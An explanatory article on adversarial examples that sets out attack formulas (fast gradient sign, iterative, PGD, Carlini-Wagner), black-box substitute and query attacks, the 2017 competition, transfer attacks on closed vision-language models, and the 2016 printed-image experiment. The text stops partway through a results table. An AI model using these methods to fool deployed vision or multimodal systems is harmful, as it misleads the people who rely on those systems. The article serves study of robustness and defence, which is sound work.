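# Adversarial examples as a safety problem: from printed images to deployed systems

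## What an adversarial example is and what was known before 2016

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a machine-learning model handles it wrongly. The best-known cases are photographs. For example, a person still sees a panda in the altered picture, but an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, labels it a gibbon. The attacker changes only the input to a finished model and does not need to corrupt its training data or steal the model, which are other kinds of attack.

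For some years, research on adversarial examples dealt with image files fed directly to a classifier. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, then showed that many such images still fool a classifier after being printed on an office printer and photographed with a phone. This extended the problem to robots, surveillance systems and any other system that relies on a camera.

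The field has no agreed definition of "adversarial example", as Goodfellow (2018) acknowledges. He says he coined the term while helping to write the paper that introduced it, and he prefers the wording in OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017): inputs that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". That wording does not require the change to be small, whereas Kurakin and colleagues specify data that someone has modified "very slightly". The difference starts to matter when attackers move from image files to physical objects, because a sticker in plain sight can fool a model too. It is cleaner to treat smallness as a separate condition that a given attacker may or may not have to meet.

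### What a classifier computes

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, so a picture 300 pixels wide and 300 high is a list of 270,000 numbers. The classifier turns that list into a much shorter one, which gives a probability for each category it has learned, such as 99.9% airplane and 0.1% cat. It does this with a model, a long calculation whose result depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A training procedure runs labelled images through the model and adjusts the weights until the answers match the labels. Training Inception, Google's image classifier, took millions of images, according to *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, by Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot.

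To adjust the weights, the procedure needs a number for how wrong an answer is. This number is the loss. Classifiers of this kind commonly use the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct category:

J(X, y) = −log p(y | X)

where X is the image and y its correct category. If the model gives the correct category 99%, the loss is about 0.01. At 50% it is 0.69, and at 1% it is 4.6.

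The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number that could be changed, giving the direction in which the loss would move and how steeply. Training computes the slopes for the weights and moves each weight a little so that the loss falls. An attacker uses the same calculation but leaves the weights alone and computes the slopes for the pixels. Moving each pixel a little so that the loss rises makes the correct answer less probable. Patterson's *Adversarial Examples (In 15 minutes or less)* sets out this contrast in two lines of algebra.

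### How large a change is

The perturbation is what the attacker adds to the original image: a list of 270,000 small numbers, some positive and some negative. Researchers mostly measure its size in one of two ways. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line length of the whole change: square every entry, add the squares, take the root. (*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) adds a third, L0, which counts how many pixels differ at all.)

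Kurakin and colleagues measured perturbations with L∞ and set a limit on it, called the perturbation budget and written ε. With ε = 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, an attacker can change a red value of 100 to anything from 84 to 116, and can change every other value in the picture by up to 16 at the same time. Kurakin and colleagues went no higher than 16 in their main experiments because people see such a change as faint noise, if they see it at all. Many papers put pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, where an ε of 16 becomes about 0.063, so readers need to know the scale to interpret ε.

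The two distances can differ greatly. Changing a single value from 0 to 255 gives a distance of 255 by both measures. Shifting all 270,000 values by 16 instead gives an L∞ distance of only 16 but an L2 distance of about 8,300. Neither distance measures what a person would notice, but researchers use them as stand-ins because they are easy to compute.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

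Whether an attack counts as a success depends on assumptions about the attacker, which security researchers write down as a threat model. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, divides the threat model into the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability.

On the goal, the main distinction is between an untargeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong answer, and a targeted attack, which aims at one chosen wrong answer. An untargeted attack on a classifier with many categories can produce rather dull mistakes. Kurakin and colleagues give the example of one breed of sled dog taken for another. A targeted attack can ask for "airplane". (Biggio and Roli use the words differently. They call the error "generic" or "specific", and keep "targeted" for an attack on a particular user or service. Research on images has mostly gone the other way.)

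Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute the gradient directly. Few real attackers have this access, but assuming it gives the defender a worst case to test against. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the parameters. They must either send inputs to the model and observe its outputs, or attack a model of their own and hope for transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. Biggio and Roli argue that even a black-box attacker knows something about the target. Someone attacking an animal image classifier, for example, knows that its inputs are pixels and can guess that it was trained on pictures of animals.

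An attacker's capability includes both the budget and the point at which the attacker can intervene. Fooling a model is far easier for someone who can edit the image file than for someone who can only put an object in front of a camera. Early work on neural networks assumed that the attacker could edit the file, usually without discussing that assumption.

A threat model makes it possible to measure robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Robust accuracy can be far lower than ordinary accuracy. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a simple model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its accuracy was 98.4% on unaltered digits and 1% under an attack with ε = 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale. People can still read the digits easily after a change of a quarter of the full range,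 because the images are almost pure black and white. Ordinary accuracy is also an unreliable way to rank models that may be attacked. Biggio and Roli describe two hypothetical classifiers, of which the one that is better on clean data degrades faster as the attack grows stronger, so a designer who expects attackers should choose the other.

### From spam filters to a panda

The first adversarial examples were emails. A simple spam filter gives each word a weight and adds the weights up. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and shortly afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to the words of a message could get it past such a filter while leaving it readable. Spammers did this in practice by misspelling words that filters associated with spam and adding words typical of legitimate mail. Biggio and Roli object that many later papers date the field from 2014 and the arrival of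 deep networks. Their objection is reasonable, and Goodfellow, a deep-learning researcher, also begins the timeline in his slides (2017) with Dalvi in 2004.

A filter that only adds up weights is easy to evade, and earlier work had reported that non-linear malware detectors held up better. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper by Biggio, Corona and colleagues that went online in 2017, gave a general method for attacking both kinds. The detector computes a score g(x) for a file x and flags the file as malicious when the score is positive. The attacker starts from a malicious file x⁰ and looks for the x with the lowest score, subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max, where d is a suitable distance and d_max is the most the attacker can change. A score just below zero would evade detection, but the defender could then catch the file by moving the threshold slightly,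 so the attacker does better to seek a score low enough that the detector is confidently wrong.

Following the gradient downhill can lead to files unlike anything in the training data, for which the score is unreliable. So they added a second term, called mimicry, which pulls the attack towards known harmless files. According to the summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, attacks on neural networks had little success without mimicry, and a great deal with it when the attacker knew the model perfectly.

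Their main test used PDF files carrying malware, where an attacker can add content but cannot safely remove any. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) recounts that adding fewer than ten keywords was enough to evade a linear version of the detector. They also altered an image of a handwritten 3 until a classifier classified it as a 7, although a person would still clearly see a 3.

Later in 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that the problem also affected the deep networks that had just begun to dominate computer vision, and they named the altered inputs "adversarial examples". They looked for the smallest change, in L2 distance, that would make a network give a label they had chosen. For one set of unrelated photographs they chose "ostrich", and the network labelled every altered picture an ostrich, though the pictures looked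 unchanged to a person. Fooling a network with changes people couldn't see was new. Biggio and colleagues had already fooled neural networks on small problems, but Szegedy and colleagues fooled classifiers of ordinary photographs trained on ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled images. They also found that an example made for one network often fooled others with a different design or different training data.

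A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues took a photograph that GoogLeNet, a strong Google network of the time, classified as "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They added a perturbation computed from the gradient in a single step, and the network classified the result as "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. It classified the perturbation alone, which looks like coloured static, as "nematode" with 8.2% confidence. The picture became the standard illustration of adversarial examples, partly because the network's confidence was higher for "gibbon" than for "panda". Stronger evidence than this single photograph comes from a standard test set of handwritten digits, where another network misclassified 89.4% of the images altered in the same way, at ε = 0.25 on the 0 to 1 pixel scale, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

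The budget for the panda was 0.007 on the scale that GoogLeNet uses internally. Goodfellow and colleagues describe this as the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* states that the change was made to the 32-bit numbers that enter the network and was too small to alter the 8-bit picture at all. If so, saving the adversarial panda as a normal image file would have restored the original picture.

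### Why random noise does not do the same

The perturbation looks like static, but poor image quality alone doesn't explain the network's errors, because much stronger random noise causes fewer of them. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. This left the digits hardly legible to a person, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial perturbations with a typical size of about 0.06, some sixteen times smaller, reduced its accuracy to 0%.

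The reason is that random changes mostly cancel. Suppose the score for "panda" were a plain sum over the picture's 270,000 values, and changing any value by the full budget moved the score by one unit, up for some values and down for others. Random noise would push about half of the values the way the attacker wants and half the opposite way. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that its average effect is zero. The typical net change is about the square root of 270,000, or 520 units. An attacker who has the gradient knows the right direction for every value and can move the score by all 270,000 units. This change has the same L∞ distance as the noise but is about 500 times as effective. A real network is not a plain sum, so the ratio only illustrates why the direction of a change matters so much more than its size.

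It also suggests that anything that disrupts the perturbation should weaken the attack, because the attack depends on a huge number of tiny changes that all push the model toward an error.

### The question open in 2016

Printing and photographing an image substantially changes its pixel values. Ink spreads on the paper, the light in the room shifts the colours, the lens blurs the image, and the sensor records its own grid of pixels, which does not line up with the original. An attacker who controls only the printed sheet therefore cannot choose the value of any pixel that reaches the network.

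Kurakin and colleagues observed that all earlier work on small perturbations to neural networks assumed an attacker who could feed data straight into the model. That assumption is fair for a spam filter or a malware detector, where the attack is a file, but not for a robot or a surveillance camera, which captures its own images. In 2016 it was reasonable to think that adversarial images worked only in the laboratory and that ordinary photography would destroy the effect.

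People were deceiving recognition systems with physical objects even before the 2004 work on tricking spam filters. Matsumoto and colleagues had fooled fingerprint readers with fake fingerprints made of plastic-like material, and face recognition systems would accept a photograph of an authorised user held up to the camera. In 2016 Carlini and colleagues produced sounds that phones recognised as voice commands but people heard as garble. None of these attacks made a slight change to an otherwise normal input. The work most similar to that of Kurakin and colleagues was by Sharif and colleagues, who used printed spectacle frames to fool face recognition. They submitted it to a conference before Kurakin and colleagues made their own paper public, though it appeared afterwards. Their method changed a few pixels by a lot, while Kurakin and colleagues changed all of them by a little.

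Alexey Kurakin and Samy Bengio worked at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research group. Ian Goodfellow, who had co-written both the ostrich paper and the panda paper, was by then at OpenAI. The three wanted to know whether an image computed to fool a network as a digital file would still fool it when printed on paper.

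## How the perturbations are computed, with and without access to the model

Before printing anything, Kurakin and colleagues needed image files that fooled a network. They computed these in three ways, all using the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The simplest, which Goodfellow and colleagues named the fast gradient sign method, also produced the panda picture.

### One step along the gradient

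Finding the worst possible change to an image is hard, because a network's loss is a complicated function of hundreds of thousands of pixel values. Very close to the original image, though, the loss behaves roughly like a flat slope. Write g for the gradient, with one slope gᵢ for each pixel value, and η for the perturbation. Then

J(X + η, y) ≈ J(X, y) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

The attacker wants this sum to be as large as possible while every ηᵢ stays between −ε and ε. No term affects any other, so the attacker can maximise them one at a time. Where the slope is positive the best choice is +ε, and where it is negative the best choice is −ε. This gives the whole attack in one line:

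X_adv = X + ε · sign(∇_X J(X, y_true))

Here ∇_X J is the gradient, and "sign" replaces each slope in it with +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves by the same amount, however steep its slope. This suits an L∞ budget, which limits the change to each value separately, so moving one value leaves no less room to move the others. Under an L2 budget, the attacker would do better to change each value in proportion to its slope. The calculation needs a single run of backpropagation, the routine that training already uses to find slopes.

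To see how much this can do, take again a model whose score is a plain sum of the pixel values, this time with weights. Let the picture be 299 pixels wide and 299 high in three colours, which makes 268,203 inputs, and let every weight be either 0.001 or −0.001. Set ε to 2/255 on the 0 to 1 scale, or two brightness levels out of 255. A perturbation whose signs all match the weights moves the score by

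268,203 × 0.001 × 2/255 ≈ 2.1

A perturbation of the same size with random signs typically moves it by

√268,203 × 0.001 × 2/255 ≈ 0.004

If the score is the natural logarithm of the odds that the picture shows a panda, a drop of 2.1 divides the odds by about eight. A model that gave "panda" a probability of 80% would now give it 33%. The random perturbation would lower the original 80% by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

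The gap widens as the picture gets larger. Doubling the width and height gives four times as many inputs, so with weights of the same size, the aligned perturbation moves the score by 8.4, while the random one moves it by only about 0.008. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this linear behaviour is why networks are vulnerable, but the success of their method does not prove this by itself.

For a model that is a weighted sum, such as the one that told handwritten 3s from 7s, the approximation is exact, and no other perturbation within the budget does more damage. The method often works on deep networks too, although they are not weighted sums. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with ε = 0.1 on a scale where the pixel values had a standard deviation of about 0.5. The network misclassified 87% of the altered pictures and gave its wrong answers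 an average probability of 96.6%.

### Many small steps

A slope measured at the original image says less and less about the loss as the image moves away from it. The second of the three methods, the basic iterative method, therefore takes small steps and measures the gradient again after each one:

X₀ = X

X_{N+1} = Clip_{X,ε}{ X_N + α · sign(∇_X J(X_N, y_true)) }

The step size α was 1 on the 0 to 255 scale, so each step changed a pixel value by one brightness level. Clip keeps the result within the budget and within the range of a valid image. For a pixel value that started at X and now stands at X′, it returns

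min{ 255, X + ε, max{ 0, X − ε, X′ } }

With ε = 16, a value that started at 250 can end anywhere from 234 to 255.

Kurakin and colleagues set the number of steps to min(ε + 4, 1.25ε), which gives 5 steps at ε = 4, 20 at ε = 16 and 36 at ε = 32. They chose this rule of thumb to let the perturbation reach the edge of the budget with a manageable amount of computation. At ε = 16, a value would reach its limit in 16 steps if its slope never changed sign, so 20 steps leave a few to spare. Some values still don't reach the limit, because the slope can change sign along the way.

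Both methods push the image away from the correct category without caring where it ends up. The third picks a destination, the category that the network considers least likely for the original image:

y_LL = argmin_y p(y | X)

X_{N+1} = Clip_{X,ε}{ X_N − α · sign(∇_X J(X_N, y_LL)) }

The minus sign is needed because the attacker now wants to lower the loss for the chosen category. Any other category can replace y_LL, so the same method works for targeted attacks in general.

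Kurakin and colleagues tested all three methods against Google's Inception v3 classifier, using the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They measured top-1 accuracy, which requires the classifier to rank the right category first, and top-5 accuracy, which requires it to be among the five most probable. Even at the smallest budget, ε = 2, the fast method halved top-1 accuracy and lowered top-5 accuracy by about 40%. Accuracy barely fell further until the budget passed ε = 32. It then sank towards zero at ε = 128, but by that point the noise was so strong that people could not recognise the images either.

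The basic iterative method caused more errors than the fast method up to an ε of about 48, where it stopped improving. The least-likely-class method, also iterative, made the network misclassify most images even at fairly small budgets. In the samples of about a hundred images that Kurakin and colleagues drew for their printing experiment, the network correctly classified roughly 80% of the unaltered files. At ε = 16, its accuracy was 36% under the fast method, 28% under the basic iterative method and 1% under the least-likely-class method. None of the three methods guarantees that the network will misclassify a particular image.

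### Random starts and smallest changes

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the basic iterative method with a random starting point. Madry and colleagues proposed it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). The attacker first adds a random amount between −ε and ε to every pixel value,

X₀ = X + U(−ε, ε)

and then steps and clips as before. "Projected" refers to the clipping, which moves the image back to the nearest point inside the budget. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, call the name somewhat confusing, since the older iterative attacks project in exactly the same way and only the starting point is new. They accept that the new starting point makes the attack significantly stronger.

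A random start also lets the attacker run the attack on one picture many times and keep the most damaging result. To find out how much a single run misses, Madry and colleagues started from 100,000 random points for each picture they tested and continued each run until the loss stopped rising. The final losses were all similar, so they inferred that a network able to withstand PGD would withstand any attack that relies on gradients. The inference is reasonable, but the experiments do not prove it, because a far more damaging image could exist where gradients do not lead. PGD is nonetheless the usual test, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

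All of these attacks limit the size of the perturbation and then maximize the model's error within that limit. Szegedy and colleagues had instead searched for the smallest change that would cause a misclassification. Their search was slow, and the changes it found were so small that rounding the pixels to whole numbers could sometimes undo them.

Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner kept the aim and improved the search. The strongest attack in their *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* looks for the image that minimises

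‖X_adv − X‖₂ + c · max{ max_{i≠t} Z(X_adv)ᵢ − Z(X_adv)_t , −κ }

The first term is the L2 size of the perturbation. In the second, Z(X_adv)ᵢ is the network's raw score for category i, before conversion to probabilities, and t is the category the attacker wants. If t is "ostrich", with a score of 3, and its strongest rival is "bus", with a score of 8, the second term is 5c. The search can reduce this term by raising the ostrich score or lowering the bus score. Once "ostrich" leads by κ, the term can fall no further, and only shrinking the perturbation can reduce the total. A larger κ forces a more confident error, and c sets how much distortion the attacker will accept to produce it.

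Pixel values also have to stay between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner ensured this by writing each value as 0.5 · (tanh(w) + 1), which is in that range for any w, and searching over w instead.

The attack mattered because it broke defensive distillation, a defence that had looked strong. This defence trains a network so that its gradients become very small near the training images, which leaves most attacks with little gradient to follow. According to *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), the attack fools distilled networks, against which other attacks barely succeed.

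Researchers are still devising attacks of this kind. The Swiss computing magazine PCtipp describes one called RisingAttacK, which identifies the visual features in an image that matter most for the attacker's aim, computes how sensitive the model is to changes in them, and then alters them slightly. Its developers claim that it can manipulate all the common computer-vision systems. The article doesn't report success rates or limits on perturbation size, so it can't be used to rank RisingAttacK against PGD or the Carlini-Wagner attack.

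### Training a copy of the target

A company that sells access to a classifier doesn't give out its gradients. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) therefore trained their own model, which they called a substitute, to imitate the target. They assumed an attacker who can send pictures to the target and see the label it returns, but can't see its probabilities, parameters or training data.

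The attacker begins with a small set of suitable pictures, say ten of each handwritten digit. They send these to the target, record its labels and train the substitute on the result. A hundred pictures are far too few, so the attacker makes more, using the substitute's own gradient:

x_new = x + λ · sign(∇ₓF_label(x))

F_label(x) is the substitute's output for the label that the target gave to x, and λ is a step size, 0.1 in these experiments. Each new picture lies in a direction in which the substitute's output is changing, where the attacker most needs the target's label. The attacker sends the new pictures to the target for labelling, adds them to the old ones and trains the substitute again. The set doubles each round, so 100 pictures become 6,400 after six rounds. When Papernot and colleagues chose new pictures with random noise instead, the substitutes failed to learn.

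Once the substitute is trained, the attacker knows its parameters. They attack it with the fast gradient sign method and send the resulting images to the real target.

The first target was MetaMind, an online deep-learning service. Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits, and 36 hours later the service gave them access to a classifier with about 95% accuracy. Their substitute, which they trained starting from 150 other digits, was only 81% accurate, but MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial images they made with it, at ε = 0.3 on the 0 to 1 scale. To test whether the attack needed images from the same collection, they repeated it starting from 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad. The new substitute classified just 67% of digits correctly, and the attack still succeeded 78.72% of the time.

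They then attacked digit classifiers that Amazon's and Google's services had trained for them. After 800 queries, Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of the adversarial images and Google's 88.94%. The substitutes were logistic regression models, which turn weighted sums of the pixels into probabilities and are simpler than deep networks.

The experiment establishes that an attacker does not need the model's parameters. Papernot and colleagues could not see how the services trained the classifiers, and they never learned what kind of model Google was using. But these figures do not show how often an outsider could fool a commercial product. Papernot and colleagues attacked classifiers in their own accounts, on an easy task, with a perturbation budget nearly five times the 16/255 that Kurakin and colleagues used.

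They were less convincing when they concluded that the substitute's design has a limited effect. In one comparison of adversarial images, the success rate for most designs did level off between 72% and 80%. But in another test, at ε = 0.4, nine designs gave success rates from 43% to 76%, and an exact copy of the target's design had the highest. An attacker who guesses the target's design badly may therefore succeed much less often.

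An attack computed on a substitute can also succeed where a direct attack fails. Some defences make a network's gradient useless to an attacker without correcting the network's mistakes, an effect that Papernot and colleagues named gradient masking. They trained one network to resist perturbations of 0.15 and attacked it at 0.4. Images computed from the network's own gradient fooled it 43% of the time, while images computed from a substitute's unmasked gradient fooled it 71% of the time. For a network trained to resist perturbations of 0.3, the direct attack did better, succeeding 30% of the time against 10% for the substitute. A defender who tests only with white-box attacks can therefore overestimate a defence, even though white-box attackers know more about the model.

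All of these methods rely on transfer. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow reported in *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) that adversarial examples transfer between different kinds of model as well as between neural networks. In their account of the 2017 competition, Kurakin and colleagues reported that the share of examples that transfer ranges from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the data.

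### Attacking through queries alone

An attacker with unlimited queries to the target does not need a substitute model. If the target returns probabilities, the attacker can estimate the slope for one pixel value by raising it slightly, lowering it slightly, and comparing the two outputs. Doing this for all 268,203 values of one picture would take more than half a million queries for a single gradient. The attacker can use fewer queries by altering the whole picture in random directions and averaging those directions, weighting each by how much the output changed. This estimate is rough, but the fast gradient sign method uses only the signs of the gradient and works even if many of them are wrong.

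*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) also attacked a model without internal access, in this case Google Cloud Vision. This was a harder and more realistic target than the Google service in Papernot's experiment, where the customer supplied the training data. Google had trained Cloud Vision on large amounts of its own data and sold it ready for use.

Some services return only a label, so an attacker has no probabilities to compare. Jonas Rauber helped develop the Boundary Attack for this case. It starts from a picture that the model already gets wrong and moves it towards the original in small steps, keeping only the steps that leave the model wrong. The final picture looks like the original but still gets the wrong label.

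Query attacks usually take much longer per image than attacks that use a substitute model. They require no training beforehand, so they suit an attacker who needs only a few images. The queries can reveal the attacker or exceed a quota.

### The competition of 2017

By 2017 researchers had developed many attacks and defences, but these had been tested mostly by their own inventors. A researcher who proposes a defence has little reason to look for an attack that breaks it. Google Brain therefore organised a competition, led by Kurakin, at that year's NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Entrants submitted programs, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence.

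An attacking program received a picture and a limit on the size of the perturbation, and had to produce an adversarial image for classifiers that it could neither inspect nor query. The organisers drew the limit at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 out of 255. For the final, they collected 5,000 new pictures and kept them secret. An attack scored a point whenever it fooled a defence on a picture, and a defence scored a point whenever it classified an altered picture correctly. Afterwards the organisers also calculated each entry's result against its most difficult opponent.

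| Track | Entries | Winner's average score | Best baseline supplied by the organisers | Winner against its most difficult opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted attack | 91 | 78.2% | 34.6% | 13.6% |
| Targeted attack | 65 | 40.2% | 20.0% | 0% |
| Defence | 107 | 95.3% | 77.3% | 11.8% |

The last column matters most for security because a real attacker would always use the attack that works best against the defence. The winning defence classified 95% of all adversarial images correctly, but only 12% of those from the attack that worked best against it. The defence in 24th place had the best worst-case result, at 53.6%. The attacks' success also varied by defence, and no untargeted attack fooled every defence more than about 34% of the time.

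One team, from Tsinghua University, won all three tracks. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) describes its attack, which addresses a weakness of the iterative methods. They follow one model's gradient so closely that they exploit that model's quirks, and the result transfers badly. A single large step transfers better but is weak to begin with. The team kept the small steps and made each one follow a running total of all the gradients so far:

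g_{N+1} = μ · g_N + ∇_X J / ‖∇_X J‖₁

X_{N+1} = Clip{ X_N + α · sign(g_{N+1}) }

Dividing by ‖∇_X J‖₁, the sum of the absolute slopes, prevents one steep gradient from outweighing the others. The team set μ to 1, so old gradients kept their full weight, and took ten steps of ε/10.

It also attacked eight networks by averaging their raw scores and treating the result as a single model. A perturbation that fools all eight is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of any one of them. Four of the networks had already received some training on adversarial examples, which made them more like the defences other teams would submit.

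In 2017, it was feasible to make an unknown model misclassify an image, but attackers mostly could not choose which answer it gave. The team saw no transfer in its targeted attacks, so for the targeted track it attacked widely used public networks, which works if a defender has built on one of them.

*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) improved on the winning attack by randomly transforming the picture before measuring each gradient, so that the perturbation could not rely on the exact position of the pixels. This raised the average success rate from 66.4% to 73.0% against the three best defences from the competition and three of the baseline networks.

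### Transfer to today's closed models

The hardest targets are now commercial vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. Their makers don't publish the parameters, so attackers work with publicly available networks instead. The models also don't choose from a fixed list of categories, so attackers aim for a second picture rather than a wrong label. They adjust the perturbation until the public networks represent the altered picture much as they represent the second one, and hope that the closed model will do the same.

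Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, do this with five public models at once. Much of the set-up resembles work from ten years earlier. The budget is 16/255 and the step 1/255, as in the work of Kurakin and colleagues, though with 300 steps instead of 20, and the 1,000 starting pictures come from the 2017 competition. The main change is in what the attack matches. It compares the altered picture with the second picture both as a whole and part by part, on copies with varied brightness and colour balance. In a smaller test on 100 pairs of pictures, leaving out those variations lowered the average success rate from 85.5% to 67.5%.

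In August 2026 tests on five recent commercial models, the attack succeeded on 55.7% to 61.4% of pictures with three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, 75.6% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% with Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, for an average of 66.7% across the five. The perturbations were computed without querying the target models. Two older methods, run for comparison on a slightly earlier set of commercial models, succeeded less than 1% of the time.

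How impressive this is depends on what counts as success. Jia and colleagues had each model describe the altered picture and the second picture, then asked another model, GPT-4o, to rate how similar the two descriptions were. They counted a rating of at least 0.5 out of 1 as a success, which roughly means the descriptions share a main subject. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) also reports results at a threshold of 0.9, where its own attack, the best of those compared, succeeded 3% to 15% of the time. Both papers include results for an older attack, M-Attack. Against GPT-5.4, it succeeded on 21.9% of pictures at the lower threshold and 0.3% at the higher one, although the two set-ups may differ in other ways. So an attacker can often make a closed model report the wrong subject, but can seldom make it describe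 the chosen picture closely.

Newer models are not reliably harder to fool. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found that small models of the GPT-5 series resisted its attack better than those of the GPT-4.1 series. In tests by Jia and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 did somewhat better than Claude Opus 4.8, which the attack fooled 82.2% of the time, but Gemini 3.7 Flash did slightly worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash. The attack in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) succeeded more often on Claude 4.7 (76.5%) than on Claude 4.6 (69.2%). Letting a model reason at length before it answers does not seem to help much. At the 0.9 threshold, the frequency-domain attack succeeded on 12.1% of pictures with Claude Opus 4.6 in standard mode and 15.0% in thinking mode.

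## The 2016 experiment with printed and photographed images

Kurakin and colleagues computed each perturbation as they would for a digital attack on Inception v3, without adjusting it to survive printing and photography. They then printed the altered image, photographed the page and gave the photo to the same network.

### From image file to photograph

Each sheet contained several adversarial images, each next to its clean original. The researchers saved the sheets as PNG files, a format that keeps every pixel value exactly, and converted them to PDFs. They printed the PDFs at 600 dots per inch on a Ricoh MP C5503 printer, which scaled each page to fit the paper, and photographed the pages by hand with a Nexus 5x phone.

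Pictures in a hand-held photo are slightly tilted and vary in size, but the network only accepts square images of a fixed size. The researchers therefore put a QR code in each corner of the sheet. A program located the four codes, stretched the photo until they sat at set coordinates, and cropped each picture from its known position. If the program failed to find a code, the researchers discarded the whole photo, and they typically lost 3% to 6% of the images this way.

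The researchers took the photos in normal indoor light, with the phone pointed roughly straight at the page. They deliberately didn't control the angle, distance or lighting carefully, because they wanted to see whether the perturbations would survive such variation. But they didn't seek out hard conditions, such as steep angles or extreme lighting.

Photos of the printed clean originals served as the control. A network can fail on a photo simply because the printout is poor, and the control photos showed how often that happened. Each picture therefore produced four results, one each for the clean file, the adversarial file, the clean photo and the adversarial photo.

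The experiment tested three attacks at budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, for a total of twelve conditions. For each condition the researchers used two samples of 102 pictures. They drew one at random from the ImageNet validation images, to estimate how well an attacker would do with an arbitrary picture. The other, which they called "prefiltered", represented an attacker who has the model and can therefore test the attack on a computer first and print only the pictures on which it works. It contained only pictures that the network classified correctly when clean and wrongly when altered, with the true category missing from its top five answers. The network's top prediction also had to have a probability of at least 80%.

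### The destruction rate

A drop in accuracy doesn't reveal how many successful attacks the camera undid. For that, Kurakin and colleagues defined the destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial images that stop working after a transformation. Let C(X, y) be 1 if the network assigns image X to category y, and 0 if it does not. Let T be the transformation, here printing, photographing and cropping. For n pictures, numbered by k, the destruction rate is

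d = Σₖ C(Xᵏ, yᵏ) · [1 − C(Xᵏ_adv, yᵏ)] · C(T(Xᵏ_adv), yᵏ) / Σₖ C(Xᵏ, yᵏ) · [1 − C(Xᵏ_adv, yᵏ)]

where yᵏ is the true category of picture k. The denominator counts the pictures that the network classified correctly when clean and wrongly when altered, which are the attack's successes as a file. The numerator counts those among them that the network classifies correctly again after the transformation.

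Suppose an attacker tries ten pictures, with these results:

| Number of pictures | Clean file | Adversarial file | Photo of adversarial print |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 2 | right | right | right |
| 1 | right | right | wrong |
| 2 | right | wrong | right |
| 3 | right | wrong | wrong |

The attack succeeded on five pictures as files but failed on two of those as photos, so the destruction rate is 2/5, or 40%. Accuracy on the adversarial images rose only from 30% as files to 40% as photos, because one picture that had resisted the attack as a file was misclassified as a photo. That picture lowers the accuracy but isn't counted in the destruction rate.

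An attack counts as surviving even if photographing the image changes the network's answer from one wrong label to another. This measure suits an attacker who will accept any mistake, but it doesn't show whether a mistake the attacker chose survives. Other researchers soon adopted it. For example, *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) applies it to photos taken from different distances.

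### Results for randomly chosen pictures

These are the results for the random samples, counting an answer as correct only if the network ranked the true category first:

| Attack | ε | Clean file | Adversarial file | Clean photo | Adversarial photo | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 16 | 85.3% | 36.3% | 79.8% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Fast | 8 | 77.5% | 30.4% | 70.6% | 49.0% | 33.3% |
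| Fast | 4 | 77.5% | 33.3% | 72.5% | 52.9% | 46.7% |
| Fast | 2 | 71.6% | 35.3% | 65.7% | 54.5% | 61.1% |
| Basic iterative | 16 | 81.4% | 28.4% | 72.9% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Basic iterative | 8 | 73.5% | 26.5% | 72.5% | 51.0% | 52.1% |
| Basic iterative | 4 | 74.5% | 12.7% | 63.7% | 48.0% | 52.4% |
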